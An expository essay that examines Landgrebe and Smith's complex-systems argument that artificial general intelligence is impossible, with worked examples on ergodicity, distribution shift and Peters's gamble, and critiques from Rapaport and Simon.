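# The complex-systems argument that machines cannot match human intelligence

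## The book and the ideas its argument uses

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody will ever build a computer with the general intelligence of a human being. They reason that because computers work by calculating, engineers can make one behave like a natural system only if they have a mathematical description good enough to predict that system's behaviour. They argue that the human brain and nervous system belong to a class of systems that mathematics cannot describe this well, and that faster chips will not change that. They compare the hope of building a human-level machine to that of building a perpetual motion machine.

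They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible. They define AGI as AI that is at least as intelligent as humans, or that copes with the human world about as well as humans do. The book's title follows from this claim because, in their view, only a machine with AGI could take over the world. They also place the limit well below the human level, since they say engineers cannot build a machine that matches the general cognitive performance of a crow.

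Landgrebe works in science and business and has a background in mathematics, bioinformatics, brain research and philosophy. He founded Cognotekt, a German AI company that has supplied systems for insurance claims, real estate management and medical billing since 2013. Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. He works on ontology, which in data science means systematically describing the kinds of things in a field so that separate databases can share terms. His work led to an international standard, ISO/IEC 21838. The university announced the book in an August 2022 press release, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world*. Some writers date the book to 2023, the year on Routledge's copyright page.

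Landgrebe and Smith developed the claim over several papers, and their grounds for it changed. In *Making AI Meaningful Again* (March 2019, published in *Synthese* in 2021), they criticised the deep neural networks of the day, chiefly those for translation, and proposed using formal ontologies to make up for their weaknesses. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (December 2019), they went further and argued that AGI is impossible because it would have to hold open-ended dialogues with people, and there can be no mathematical model of human dialogue.

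Two years later, Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, lowered the standard from human conversation to the abilities of insects. They took this standard from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted robots that could move around in changing surroundings and sense enough to stay alive and reproduce. They argued that engineers could not build even such a robot, because its surroundings consist of systems that nobody can model. The book then turned to the brain. In a review, Simon (2023) distinguishes an "argument from coping", on which a machine would have to model the complex systems around it, from an "argument from emulation", on which it would have to model the human neurocognitive system. An objection that defeats one of these arguments may not defeat the other.

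Routledge published a second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in 2025, with the same core argument and a new chapter on the status of physics. On 9 October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith defended the claim again in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, where they answer two replies. The theoretical reply is that neural networks can approximate a very wide class of functions, and that a computer can in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain. The empirical reply is that AI scores on standard tests have risen steadily.

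### The comparison with Dreyfus

Landgrebe and Smith report that friendly audiences most often told them they were repeating the mistake of earlier sceptics. The best known of these sceptics is the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom they discuss in their foreword under the heading "A new affaire Dreyfus?". Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) attacked symbolic AI, the dominant method of its time, in which programmers wrote out knowledge and reasoning as explicit logical rules. According to Landgrebe and Smith, Dreyfus held that this method had to fail because human mental processes do not follow a logical pattern. On this view, a thought in logical form is only the end product of a small part of what the mind does.

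Dreyfus drew on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that people first understand things by dealing with them practically in a familiar world, and only later, if at all, through rules and descriptions. Landgrebe and Smith think Dreyfus was right about AI from the beginning, but they replace his reasons with ones from the mathematics of complex systems.

The mathematical argument that replaces Dreyfus's is meant to apply to AI of any design. An argument about how people think counts against a program only if the program has to think in the same way, and Dreyfus's examples were programs that followed hand-written rules. The authors apply the mathematical argument to symbolic programs, neural networks and any other type of AI software that someone might invent. Because they make a claim about what mathematics can model, it can also be tested against theorems and measurements, which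 hardly bear on the ideas Dreyfus took from Heidegger.

The book does not break completely with Dreyfus's tradition. Its account of perception, will and obligation draws on Max Scheler, Adolf Reinach and other realist followers of Edmund Husserl. Husserl founded phenomenology, the movement from which Heidegger also came. These philosophers shape the book's account of what intelligence is, but its argument that machines cannot have intelligence relies on the mathematics.

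### What the authors accept

Landgrebe and Smith call themselves "fervent optimists" about narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. In 2019 they had already listed areas where neural networks outdo people, including games such as Go and industrial automation, where the work is repetitive and the data are easy to digitise. Another was the search for hidden patterns, as when a network found a correlation between features of the retina and risk factors for heart disease.

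Their view of what narrow AI can do has expanded. In the same 2019 paper, they called neural machine translation shallow and its scores low, but in the 2022 foreword they counted text translation among the "tremendous successes" of AI. In 2026 they added that language models are very effective in software engineering, provided that people review the output carefully. These changes don't contradict the claim about AGI, but they show that a list of things machines do badly is a poor guide to where the supposed limit lies.

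Landgrebe and Smith also accept that the mind is physical. In their view, mental events are a special type of physical event in the brain and obey the same laws as the rest of nature. They call this position "nomological monism" and describe it as a version of strict materialism. They count social norms, poems and nation states as real, but they do not posit a soul or a vital force that a machine would lack. Showing that the brain is a physical object therefore does not count against their view.

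The authors accept that the brain, like all complex systems, obeys physical laws, but they write that people cannot use those laws to work out what such systems will do. In the 2026 paper, they allow that a computer might well run the calculation if someone had the equations of a brain, the values to put into them and the starting conditions. They claim that nobody can obtain these things.

### The basic concepts

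**System.** Landgrebe and Smith define a system as a totality of dynamically interrelated physical elements. Someone has to mark it off from the rest of the world by choosing how finely to divide it and which interactions to count. A steam engine, viewed as pistons that move under the pressure of a boiler, behaves predictably, and the driver can set the locomotive's speed through the pressure. In this respect it is what they call a logic system, one whose behaviour people can predict from explicit equations and logic. When the loss of energy in the boiler is included, they class the same engine as a complex system, their term for systems with properties such as dependence on context and a changing set of variables. So whether a thing counts as complex depends in part on what one wants to know about it. Size alone does not make a system complex, since they class the language model GPT-3, with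 its 175 billion adjustable numbers, as a logic system.

A **mathematical model** is a set of equations or rules that represents a system, so that calculating with the model yields information about the system. A weather forecast, for example, comes from a model of the atmosphere. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, call the forecast a partial emulation of the weather, and they hold that a machine can at best emulate the human mind in the same partial way. A partial model may be enough for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. But they hold that reproducing intelligence requires a model that is both adequate (accurate enough for its stated purpose) and synoptic (complete enough to engineer or emulate the whole system).

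**State space.** The state of a system is the list of values its variables have at a given moment. Its state space, which Landgrebe and Smith call by the physicists' term "phase space", is the set of all states it can be in, with one dimension for each variable. A crude model of a baby crawling down a hallway might have two variables, position and speed, so each state would be a point on a two-dimensional graph. When the child learns to walk, the model needs more variables, such as the angle of her body and which foot carries her weight, and the graph has no axes for them. Landgrebe and Smith use learning to walk as an example of how a complex system acquires new dimensions, and they argue that a model defined for the old space then fails. Their argument depends heavily on whether a modeller could have included the extra axes from the start.

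**Deterministic and random processes.** In a deterministic process the present state fixes the next one, while in a random, or stochastic, process it fixes only the probability of each possible next state. Snakes and ladders combines the two, because the throw of the die is random but the rules then determine where the counter goes. A random process can still be treated mathematically. Each face of a fair die has a one in six probability on every throw, so one can calculate the average length of a game. Landgrebe and Smith are concerned with processes they call erratic, such as the movement of the oil price, where political and economic events bear no consistent relation to the price that follows. In later papers they express this concern in terms of ergodicity, the property of a process whose average along one long run equals its average over all possible runs.

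**Turing-computable function.** A function assigns exactly one output to each input. It is Turing-computable if a machine can find the output for any input by following a finite list of exact instructions. The mathematician Alan Turing defined this kind of computation in 1936. A supermarket till computes such a function, with prices as the input and the total as the output. The authors stress that every AI program is ultimately a set of Turing-computable models.

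Some well-defined functions are not computable. The standard example is the halting problem, which the computer scientist William Rapaport (2022) explains in *Will AI Succeed?* The problem is to build a tool that takes any program and its input and reports whether the program will finish or run for ever. No such tool can exist, because assuming that it does leads to a contradiction. Rapaport argues that only a proof of this sort could show that human cognition is beyond computers, and that no such proof has won general acceptance.

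It is unclear how strong a claim the authors are making with the word "impossible". The book distinguishes what present technology, the laws of physics and mathematics each rule out, and says it uses the word mainly in the mathematical sense, with the halting problem as one example. Yet the 2021 paper allows that suitable methods might appear if mathematics and physics were transformed, and in the University at Buffalo release Smith says that success would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus. No such revolution could overturn the proof about the halting problem, so a claim that a future discovery could overturn is weaker, even if that discovery is very unlikely.

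**Training a neural network.** A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, writes it as f_θ(x), where x stands for the data and θ for the parameters, and notes that from one point of view its "learning" is only a repeated fitting of θ to data. The authors' favourite illustration is the spam filter. Developers collect millions of emails that people have already sorted into spam and valid mail. The program turns each email into numbers, x, and compares the network's answer, f(x), with the human verdict, y. A loss function, ℓ, converts the mismatch into a number that grows as the answer gets worse. Over n emails the average error is

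(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, a filter that misjudges 30 emails out of 1,000 has an average error of 0.03. The program changes the parameters a little in the direction that lowers this average, and repeats the step many times.

The user cares about the error on future mail. The figure of 0.03 is a fair estimate of that error only if the new mail resembles the old or, in statistical terms, comes from the same probability distribution. When spammers change their methods, the estimate is no longer reliable. Statisticians call such a difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on a distribution shift, and Landgrebe and Smith give it as the reason spam filters need retraining so often. In 2026 they made it central to their case against machine learning, arguing that human intelligence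 and its environment never supply a fixed distribution from which to learn.

The spam filter also gives their opponents an objection. The people who sorted the mail are complex systems in the authors' sense, yet the filter reproduces a small part of their behaviour without having been given a theory of spam or a model of their brains. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a trained network is itself a mathematical model, which engineers have obtained implicitly, and that it succeeds here because people sort their mail in a repetitive way. The definitions do not settle how much of the rest of human behaviour is regular enough for training to capture.

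## The argument in the authors' own terms

Landgrebe and Smith hold that far too little of human behaviour is regular enough for a machine to reproduce it. In the Foreword they set out their reasoning in numbered statements, which run roughly as follows:

- **A1.** An AGI would need an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
- **A2.** Engineers can produce such an intelligence only by emulating the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and nervous system, in software.
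- **B1.** To emulate a system in software, they need a mathematical model that lets them predict its behaviour.
- **B2.** It is impossible to build such models for complex systems.
- **B3.** The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- **B4.** Therefore nobody can emulate it in software.
- **C.** Therefore AGI is impossible.

B4 follows from B1, B2 and B3. If emulation requires a predictive model, if complex systems have no such models, and if the brain is a complex system, then nobody can emulate the brain. C follows from B4 and A2, because A2 rules out every route to human-level intelligence except emulating the brain. The authors cite only A2 and B4 for this step, but they also rely on A1, which links AGI to the kind of intelligence that A2 is about. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of A1, A2, B1, B2 and B3.

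The authors base A1 on their definition of AGI. A1 mentions only intelligence, but the definition also includes any machine that copes with the human world about as well as people do. A machine that coped by quite different means would therefore be an AGI, but A1 would cover it only if coping that well counts as comparable intelligence. The authors defend A2 separately, in later chapters, by rejecting the alternatives to emulation.

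In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith support B1 by arguing that computers execute algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models, so without a model of the system there is nothing suitable to run. In their 2023 paper, they credit Turing with the point that a machine can emulate only what someone can model mathematically. Their 2019 syllogism had the same form, but it concerned models of human dialogue, whereas they now write about models of the brain.

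In the book, Landgrebe and Smith extend the argument to the Singularity, the supposed point after which AI development becomes irreversible and uncontrollable. To reach it, an AI would have to engineer a machine more intelligent than itself, and early on it would have to persuade people to help. They say only an AGI could do this, so if AGI is impossible, the Singularity is too.

### What a model must be good enough for

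In B2 the authors mean a demanding kind of model, which they call synoptic and adequate. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, quotes their definitions. A model is synoptic if people can use it to build a system or one of its parts, or to reproduce how it behaves. It is also adequate if engineers can use it to make an artefact or an emulation that meets every requirement on a given list. Such a model may be almost exact, like Newton's model of the Earth's orbit, whose errors are about as small as the errors of measurement. It may also be an approximation that is good enough for its purpose, like a tide table that is a few minutes out but still meets a harbour master's needs.

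Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, nevertheless takes "adequate" to mean "perfect", and objects that people themselves get by with imperfect models of the world. In 2024, replying to a collection of critical essays, Landgrebe and Smith denied that their argument contains any premise about perfect emulation, and their definition supports this. But Rapaport also quotes passages in which they set the requirements very high. They write that an AGI meant to replace people at complex tasks in natural surroundings cannot rely on inexact predictions, and that driverless cars need the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, which no human driver offers. Rapaport would rather compare the number of serious accidents with the number that people cause, and an approximate model might pass that test. The plausibility of B2 therefore depends on what the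 requirements include.

Rapaport also questions B1. The authors define an emulation as one entity imitating another's behaviour, and he asks why imitation should depend on prediction. A partial model that describes or explains conversation might let a machine converse imperfectly, even if no one could use the model to predict what a given speaker will say next.

Another difficulty is that both definitions refer to what engineers can build with a model, so saying that no synoptic and adequate model of the brain is possible is close to saying that nobody can engineer an emulation of one. The authors need a way to recognise complex systems without referring to modelling, or B2 will assume what they want to prove.

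### Logic systems and complex systems

In their 2021 paper, Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with logic systems, which have a fixed state space, are ergodic in their main functions, and behave in much the same way wherever they are. The Sun and planets, considered only as bodies held together by gravity, form a logic system, and they would keep moving as they do if they were a few light weeks closer to Alpha Centauri. Landgrebe and Smith count every technical artefact as a logic system while it performs its main function. Their 2024 example is a nuclear reactor, which is a logic system in normal operation but becomes a complex one when it gets out of control. *Your Book Review* (2023), a reader's review on Astral Codex Ten, explains that an engineer can study a logic system in isolation because nothing outside it governs the motion inside.

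Complex systems are harder to pin down. Rapaport quotes a passage in which the authors describe them as systems that cannot be modelled well enough for reliable use in technology, and he remarks that this makes them unpredictable almost by definition. Read as a definition, the passage would make B2 true but empty, and everything would depend on whether the brain is such a system. The book's list of seven properties offers an independent test. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, summarises the list, and simple examples of each property are easy to find:

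- **Evolutionary change.** The boundaries of the system shift, and new kinds of element appear while old ones vanish. A language gains and loses words and constructions over the centuries.
- **Element-dependent interactions.** Different elements play different roles, which may also change. When a cell modifies a protein by phosphorylation, an enzyme called a kinase moves a phosphate group to the protein from ATP, a molecule that carries energy. A modeller has to know which molecule does what, whereas for planets it is enough to know how heavy they are and how they are moving.
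- **Force overlay.** The four basic forces of physics act in the system together. In a walking animal, gravity pulls on the limbs, electromagnetic forces drive the chemistry of the muscles, the strong force holds the atomic nuclei together, and the weak force makes a few potassium atoms decay.
- **Non-ergodicity.** Averages over the system's possible states do not reveal the path it will take. Children in a school playground fall into patterns of play, but they can drop them at any moment and for any number of reasons.
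- **Drivenness.** An outside source of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium, as warm seawater does for a hurricane.
- **Context dependence.** The system behaves differently, and may even consist of different elements, when its surroundings change. A housefly trapped behind a window pane moves erratically and cannot adapt to the glass.
- **Chaos.** Tiny differences in the starting state grow into large ones. Two double pendulums, each made by hanging one pendulum from the end of another, soon swing quite differently even if someone releases them from almost the same position.

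Machines have some of these properties too. The four forces all act in a laptop, and in a 2021 footnote Landgrebe and Smith grant that phones and laptops dissipate energy in the way the chemist Ilya Prigogine described for systems far from equilibrium. They set this aside because it usually has no bearing on the device's main function. Some of the brain's physical properties might likewise have no bearing on intelligence. Neurons leak and misfire, and Simon asks whether intelligence depends on this or whether it is just noise. A list of physical properties is not enough to answer that question, because it does not show which of them the brain uses when it thinks.

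### The argument applied to a foraging parrot

Landgrebe and Smith use a parrot looking for food to illustrate why mathematics is needed. They write that science is useful because it can describe, explain and predict, each of which is worth more than the one before. Plain English is enough to describe how a parrot forages. Explaining it takes something more, and predicting it takes a causal model, which has to be mathematical. Since they place the limit on machines below the level of a crow, the whole argument should also apply to a parrot.

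Suppose engineers want a machine that forages as intelligently as a wild parrot. By the reasoning of A2, they would have to emulate the parrot's brain and nervous system, and by B1 they would need a model that predicts what the bird will do. An ornithologist's field notes would not be enough, because they record only what the bird has done. Now suppose a storm strips the trees where the parrot usually feeds, and the parrot finds an unfamiliar fruit with a hard husk and works out how to open it.

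The parrot has just learned a skill that the model had no variable for, which is an evolutionary change. The engineers collected their data when the old trees bore fruit, so the data do not represent what the parrot does now, as one would expect of a non-ergodic process. The parrot's behaviour depends on its surroundings, it gets its energy from food, and the cells and chemicals in its brain play many roles. If its brain is also chaotic, a slight difference in its state that morning might have sent it to another tree. The parrot is therefore a complex system, as in B3. By B2, nobody can build the predictive model, so nobody can emulate the parrot, and the engineers cannot build their machine.

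In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith returned to the parrot, stressing that it can master a new situation without trial and error or relevant experience, and that nobody understands how. They accept that animals have regular habits, and in the 2021 paper they list breathing, heartbeat, sleeping and waking, and the round of hunting, feeding and resting. But they regard these as partial processes and say that even simple learning resists exact modelling. When researchers train harnessed honeybees to associate one stimulus with another, no exact model of the learning holds across laboratories, even though the laboratories use the same set-up.

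The honeybee example supports the claim that predictions of individual animals are unreliable, but the engineers in the parrot case want a machine that finds food. That machine might open the husk without anyone having predicted what a particular parrot would do. The argument rules it out only if B1 and A2 hold in a strong form, where copying an ability requires a model of the animal that has it.

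### How the versions differ

The authors have not always aimed at the same target or used the same list of properties.

| Version | What no machine can match | Properties of complex systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 paper | An insect's ability to get about and survive in changing surroundings | Variable state space, non-ergodicity, context dependence |
| 2022 book | Human general intelligence, and even that of a crow | The seven above |
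| 2024 reply to critics | Human general intelligence, and a parrot's mastery of new situations | The same seven |
| 2026 paper | Human general intelligence | Evolutionary character, dependent interactions, force overlay, non-equilibrium dynamics, context dependence, no stable state space, with non-ergodicity treated separately |

In 2021 the authors chose insects because they thought the usual definition of machine intelligence too weak. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had defined the intelligence of an agent π, written Υ(π), as a sum over all the environments μ in which it might act:

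Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, with a maximum of 1, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment with a 3-bit description has a weight of 1/8 and one with a 10-bit description a weight of 1/1,024, so simple environments count for more. Landgrebe and Smith object that a fixed description μ cannot represent what happens when a predator watches its prey and follows it through changing surroundings, and that no sum of step-by-step rewards reproduces the pattern of rewards that even a fruit fly meets. They conclude that a machine could score well on this measure and still lack the intelligence of an insect, so they turn to Brooks's standard.

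The 2021 paper's claim about ants is bolder than a claim about human intelligence. If engineers cannot match an ant, they cannot match a person either, but a single robot with an ant's abilities would refute only the claim about ants. The 2021 paper also locates the obstacle in the robot's surroundings, whereas B3 concerns the brain.

Landgrebe and Smith dropped chaos from the list in their 2026 paper, though they introduce the list with "including" and may not mean it to be complete. They now call the lack of ergodic behaviour the formal core of the argument. An objection about chaotic systems would therefore weaken the book's argument more than the 2026 paper's.

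The versions also leave open how many of the properties a system must have. In 2024, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that any one of them makes a system complex and that logic systems have none. In both of his essays, Simon takes the argument to be about systems with all seven, which he calls "fully complex".

If a single property is enough, B3 is easy to accept, since hardly anyone would deny that what a brain does depends on its context. But B2 must then hold for every system with even one of the properties, and there are counterexamples. Three bodies that attract one another by gravity can move chaotically, and their equations have no general solution that can be written as a formula, yet good approximations are often available. Simon points out that NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft landed on an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought samples back, and that NASA's DART spacecraft pushed an asteroid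 160 metres across onto a new path. The authors accept that the solar system, considered only in terms of gravity, is close to a logic system. This lets them keep their classification, but they thereby concede that a system with one of the seven properties can have an adequate model.

On the stricter reading B2 is more plausible, because a system that is chaotic, driven, non-ergodic and constantly changing its variables gives a modeller few stable features to work with. But B3 is then harder to defend, since the authors must show that the brain has all seven properties in a sense that matters. They say that human intelligence has them all. Simon replies that a healthy brain may be at or near a critical state, on the border between order and chaos, rather than chaotic. In his other essay he adds that some models and brain images suggest weak chaos in the cortex in some cases, and he doubts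 whether brains show force overlay in the relevant sense.

The argument is sound only if B2 and B3 are true of the same class of systems. The authors cannot use the loose test to show that the brain is complex and then the strict one to show that complex systems cannot be modelled.

### What "impossible" means

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three kinds of impossibility. Something is technically impossible if present technology cannot do it, and their example in 2022 was controlled nuclear fusion that produces more energy than it consumes. Something is physically impossible if it would break a law of physics. Their example is the scallop theorem, which implies that a swimmer that only opens and closes like a scallop makes no headway in a very thick fluid. Mathematical impossibility means that a mathematical problem has no solution "for a priori reasons of mathematics", so no improvement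 in data, hardware, software or human brains would help. They say they mainly use "impossible" in this sense.

They give two examples of mathematical impossibility, the halting problem and the n-body problem, which is to find a formula for the motion of several bodies under their mutual gravity. The examples support different conclusions. The halting problem proof shows that no program can determine in every case whether a given program will eventually stop. There is no such formula for n bodies, but people can still calculate the motion approximately, which can be accurate enough to get a spacecraft to an asteroid. Similarly, even if an exact model of the brain is impossible, an approximate one could be good enough to build a machine with.

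The comparison with a perpetual motion machine adds to the uncertainty, because such a machine would be physically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith use it to address an objection. Just as someone might hope that new laws of physics will one day permit perpetual motion, someone might hope that new mathematics will make it possible to model the mind. They answer that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that no such advance would ever come, and that nobody has a promising proposal. They mention two 1941 papers by the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov that raised hopes of understanding turbulence mathematically, hopes that researchers later gave up.

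Rapaport notes that Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, two advocates of AGI, had used the same comparison to argue the opposite. They wrote in 2007 that well-established physical laws count strongly against perpetual motion, while nothing in known science counts against AGI. The comparison would help Landgrebe and Smith if they could point to a law that rules out good models of complex systems, as the conservation of energy rules out an engine that runs without a source of energy.

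Rapaport splits B2 into two claims. The "Epistemic Cannot" is that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems. The "Logical Cannot" is that there could never be one. He argues that the authors assert the stronger claim, but their evidence supports only the weaker one.

Rapaport finds the weaker claim in their own wording. They say that one cannot model the central nervous system with "any existing form of mathematics", that complex systems do not meet the conditions for any known type of model, and that they will review the models that are available. On one page they expect mathematicians to discover new types of model, but then say that leaders in the field have ruled out the revolution this would require. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and adds that prehistoric hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

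Most of the book's evidence for B2 comes from a survey of methods. Simon describes the relevant chapter as a case-by-case account of why known mathematics does not suffice for particular modelling tasks. Such a survey can prove an impossibility only if it covers every possible case, and Rapaport gives a small example of a possible gap. The authors say that there are three types of logic that a computer can process, but he names three more, including relevance logic, which researchers at his and Smith's university had studied for some forty years.

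Rapaport says the closest he can find to a logical argument is a remark that any approximation of a complex system must fail because its results deviate exponentially from reality. He reads this as a point about computation time. The remark fits chaos better, because it is about how errors grow. A forecast whose errors grow exponentially can still be useful for a while.

Landgrebe and Smith replied in 2024 that the limit is not technical. They wrote that mathematics captures regularities, and that physics has shown driven, non-ergodic systems with unstable state spaces to be too irregular for mathematics to capture. They traced the limit to the foundations of human mathematical ability, which they think are almost certainly biological. This reply goes beyond saying that nobody has found a method yet, but it conflicts with the book's definition of mathematical impossibility, under which the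 shortcomings of human brains are irrelevant. If the obstacle lies in human biology, it need not hold for every possible mathematician.

The 2026 paper moves further from the book's definition, because in it Landgrebe and Smith grant that a computer might run the equations of a brain if anyone had them. They estimate that setting up the calculation would require specifying the quantum state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. They say their position is compatible with simulation in principle and claim only that the models cannot be obtained in practice. But missing measurements are a shortcoming in the data, which they had expressly distinguished in the book from a priori mathematical reasons.

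In the same paper they still call AGI mathematically impossible and describe their claim as "modal and universal", meaning that no machine will ever achieve it. Their concession about simulation does not support so strong a conclusion. If a computer could run the right model, then B2 is a statement about what people will manage to find out, and C becomes a prediction about future science and engineering that is no more certain than B2. That prediction may be well founded, and the long failure to master turbulence is some evidence for it, but new methods could overturn it.

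The prediction also has to cover models that engineers obtain by training, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that large language models are partial models of this kind. They doubt that the human mind can create mathematics that captures a complex system as a whole, even with the help of such training. They say they are confident that learning systems cannot acquire models that stay reliable while the data keep shifting. This claim is not a theorem, and experiments can test it.

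## Theorems on ergodicity and prediction

Landgrebe and Smith argue that learning systems will fail under shifting data because human beings and their surroundings are non-ergodic. Ergodicity has an exact definition, and mathematicians have proved theorems about what a learner can and cannot do without it. These theorems do not give the argument enough support, because a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to predict.

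### What ergodicity means

Suppose many copies of a process run side by side. One can average a quantity x over all N copies at a single moment t, or follow one copy for n steps and average over time:

ensemble average = (1/N) × [x₁(t) + x₂(t) + … + x_N(t)]

time average = (1/n) × [x₁(1) + x₁(2) + … + x₁(n)].

In an ergodic process, these two averages agree when N and n are very large. According to *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024), many statistical methods assume this agreement, but the assumption is seldom justified for real systems.

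The formal definition of ergodicity uses the set of all possible states, a measure μ that gives each region A of that set a probability, and a rule T that moves every state one step forward in time. The rule preserves the measure if the states that T sends into A have the same total probability as A, or μ(T⁻¹A) = μ(A). The process is then stationary, which means that its probabilities do not change over time. A region is invariant if no state ever enters or leaves it. The system is ergodic if every invariant region has a probability of 0 or 1, which means that it cannot be divided into parts of positive probability that trap whatever starts in them.

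In 1931 the American mathematician George Birkhoff proved that in an ergodic system the time average of a quantity f settles down to its expected value, E[f]:

(1/n) × [f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] → E[f] as n grows.

This holds for every starting state x, except perhaps a set of states with probability zero. Frigg and Werndl (2011), in *Explaining Thermodynamic-Like Behaviour In Terms of Epsilon-Ergodicity*, express the idea in terms of regions, so that an ergodic system spends 30% of its time in a region whose probability is 0.3. Birkhoff's theorem also covers stationary systems that are not ergodic. Their time averages still exist for almost every starting state, but can differ from one starting state to another.

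Landgrebe and Smith call a process non-ergodic if its time average does not exist or if it differs from the ensemble average on some possible runs. Without a stable average, the past may be no guide to the future, but if each run has its own average, a forecaster can find it by watching that run for long enough. In their 2021 paper, they overlooked this possibility when they wrote that nobody can deduce laws from observing a non-ergodic system for any length of time.

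### Peters's gamble

To illustrate non-ergodicity, Landgrebe and Smith use a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round, a fair coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. For a player who starts with £100, there are four equally likely results after two rounds: £225, £90, £90 and £36. Their average is £110.25, or growth of 5% a round, yet three of the four are losses.

The average grows by 5% a round because ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But over many rounds, a player wins about half the time, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical player therefore loses about 5% a round, since √0.9 is about 0.949. After 100 rounds, the average over all possible players is about £13,150, but someone with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52p. About 86% of players have lost money, and a few very large winnings pull up the average.

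A model of two lines yields all these figures:

wealth after a round = r × wealth before it

r = 1.5 or 0.6, each with probability ½.

*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) shows that in gambles of this kind the change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic, although wealth itself is not. Here the expected change is ½ × ln 1.5 + ½ × ln 0.6, or about −0.053 a round, which is the average both across players and over time. Whether a process is ergodic therefore depends partly on the quantity one measures.

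Landgrebe and Smith answer that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, and does not show that people can model non-ergodic phenomena as regular, by which they mean having recurrent patterns. They are right that a toy gamble shows nothing about the predictability of brains. But the gamble is non-ergodic and still easy to model, so something other than non-ergodicity must make real complex systems hard to model. If that is a lack of recurrent patterns, Landgrebe and Smith need separate evidence that human behaviour has too few of them.

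Peters's gamble is also a poor test of non-ergodicity because the probabilities of different levels of wealth change from round to round. *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) points out that a person's wealth is usually not even stationary, since it grows or shrinks instead of fluctuating around a long-run average. The difference between a non-ergodic process and one whose probabilities change is crucial to the authors' claims about machine learning.

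### From non-ergodic data to distribution shift

The 2026 paper's derivation begins with the average training error, such as the spam filter's 0.03, which statisticians call the empirical risk. Developers use it to estimate the true risk, which is the expected error on a fresh example from the same distribution, D:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Landgrebe and Smith then suppose that the training data come from one distribution, D₀, and the data encountered in use come from another, D₁. In that case, a low training error guarantees nothing about later errors. They write this condition as D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀ and say it always holds for human intelligence and its environment, because both are non-ergodic.

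The union sign normally joins sets, so the formula presumably means that the later data include cases that D₀ could never have produced. A shift can increase a model's error rate even without such cases. Suppose a spam filter misjudges 1% of personal mail and 11% of newsletters, and newsletters make up 20% of the mail while the rest is personal. Its overall error rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. If newsletters grow to 70% of the mail, the error rate rises to 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 11% = 8%, although no new kind of mail has arrived.

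The authors are right about what follows if D₀ and D₁ differ. But they infer that the two must differ because the process is non-ergodic, and that step is doubtful. Within a single run, the probabilities can differ between training and use only if the process is non-stationary. Non-ergodicity means only that one run may not represent all the others.

Ergodicity does not protect a learner from shift either. Imagine a market that switches between calm and panic at random, on average once every ten years. If the chance of a switch never changes, the market is ergodic, and in the long run it spends a fixed share of its time in each condition. But a program trained on five calm years has no data about panics. Birkhoff's theorem concerns the limit of infinitely long runs, and Shalizi and Kontorovich note in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (2013) that ergodic processes can approach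 their long-run averages arbitrarily slowly.

### A stationary process that is not ergodic

An example shows the difference between the two properties. Someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it forever. The "heads coin" lands heads 90% of the time, and the "tails coin" 10%.

This process is stationary. To someone who has seen no tosses, the chance of heads is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5 on the first toss and on the thousandth. The chance of three heads in a row is 36.5% at any point in the sequence. But the process is not ergodic, because the share of heads in any one run settles at 0.9 or 0.1 rather than 0.5. In the formal definition, the runs of the heads coin form an invariant region with probability ½.

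Suppose the first five tosses are all heads. The heads coin produces that result with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the tails coin with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. The ratio is 9⁵ = 59,049. Since both coins were equally likely at the start, the odds are now 59,049 to 1 that this is the heads coin. A forecaster can put the chance of heads on the next toss at almost exactly 90%, and has no reason to expect that chance to change. Mixed results also help identify the coin. Each head multiplies the odds by 9 and each tail divides them by 9, so four heads and a tail give odds of 729 to 1.

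| Process | Stationary? | Ergodic? | What the past reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin, tossed for ever | Yes | Yes | The chance of heads |
| The heads coin or the tails coin, picked at random and tossed for ever | Yes | No | Which coin it is, and so the chance of heads |
| Wealth in Peters's gamble | No | No | The two multipliers and how often each occurs |
| A coin whose bias someone keeps changing at whim | No | No | Perhaps nothing about later tosses |

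Landgrebe and Smith need human behaviour to resemble the coin with the changing bias, and non-ergodicity alone does not show that it does.

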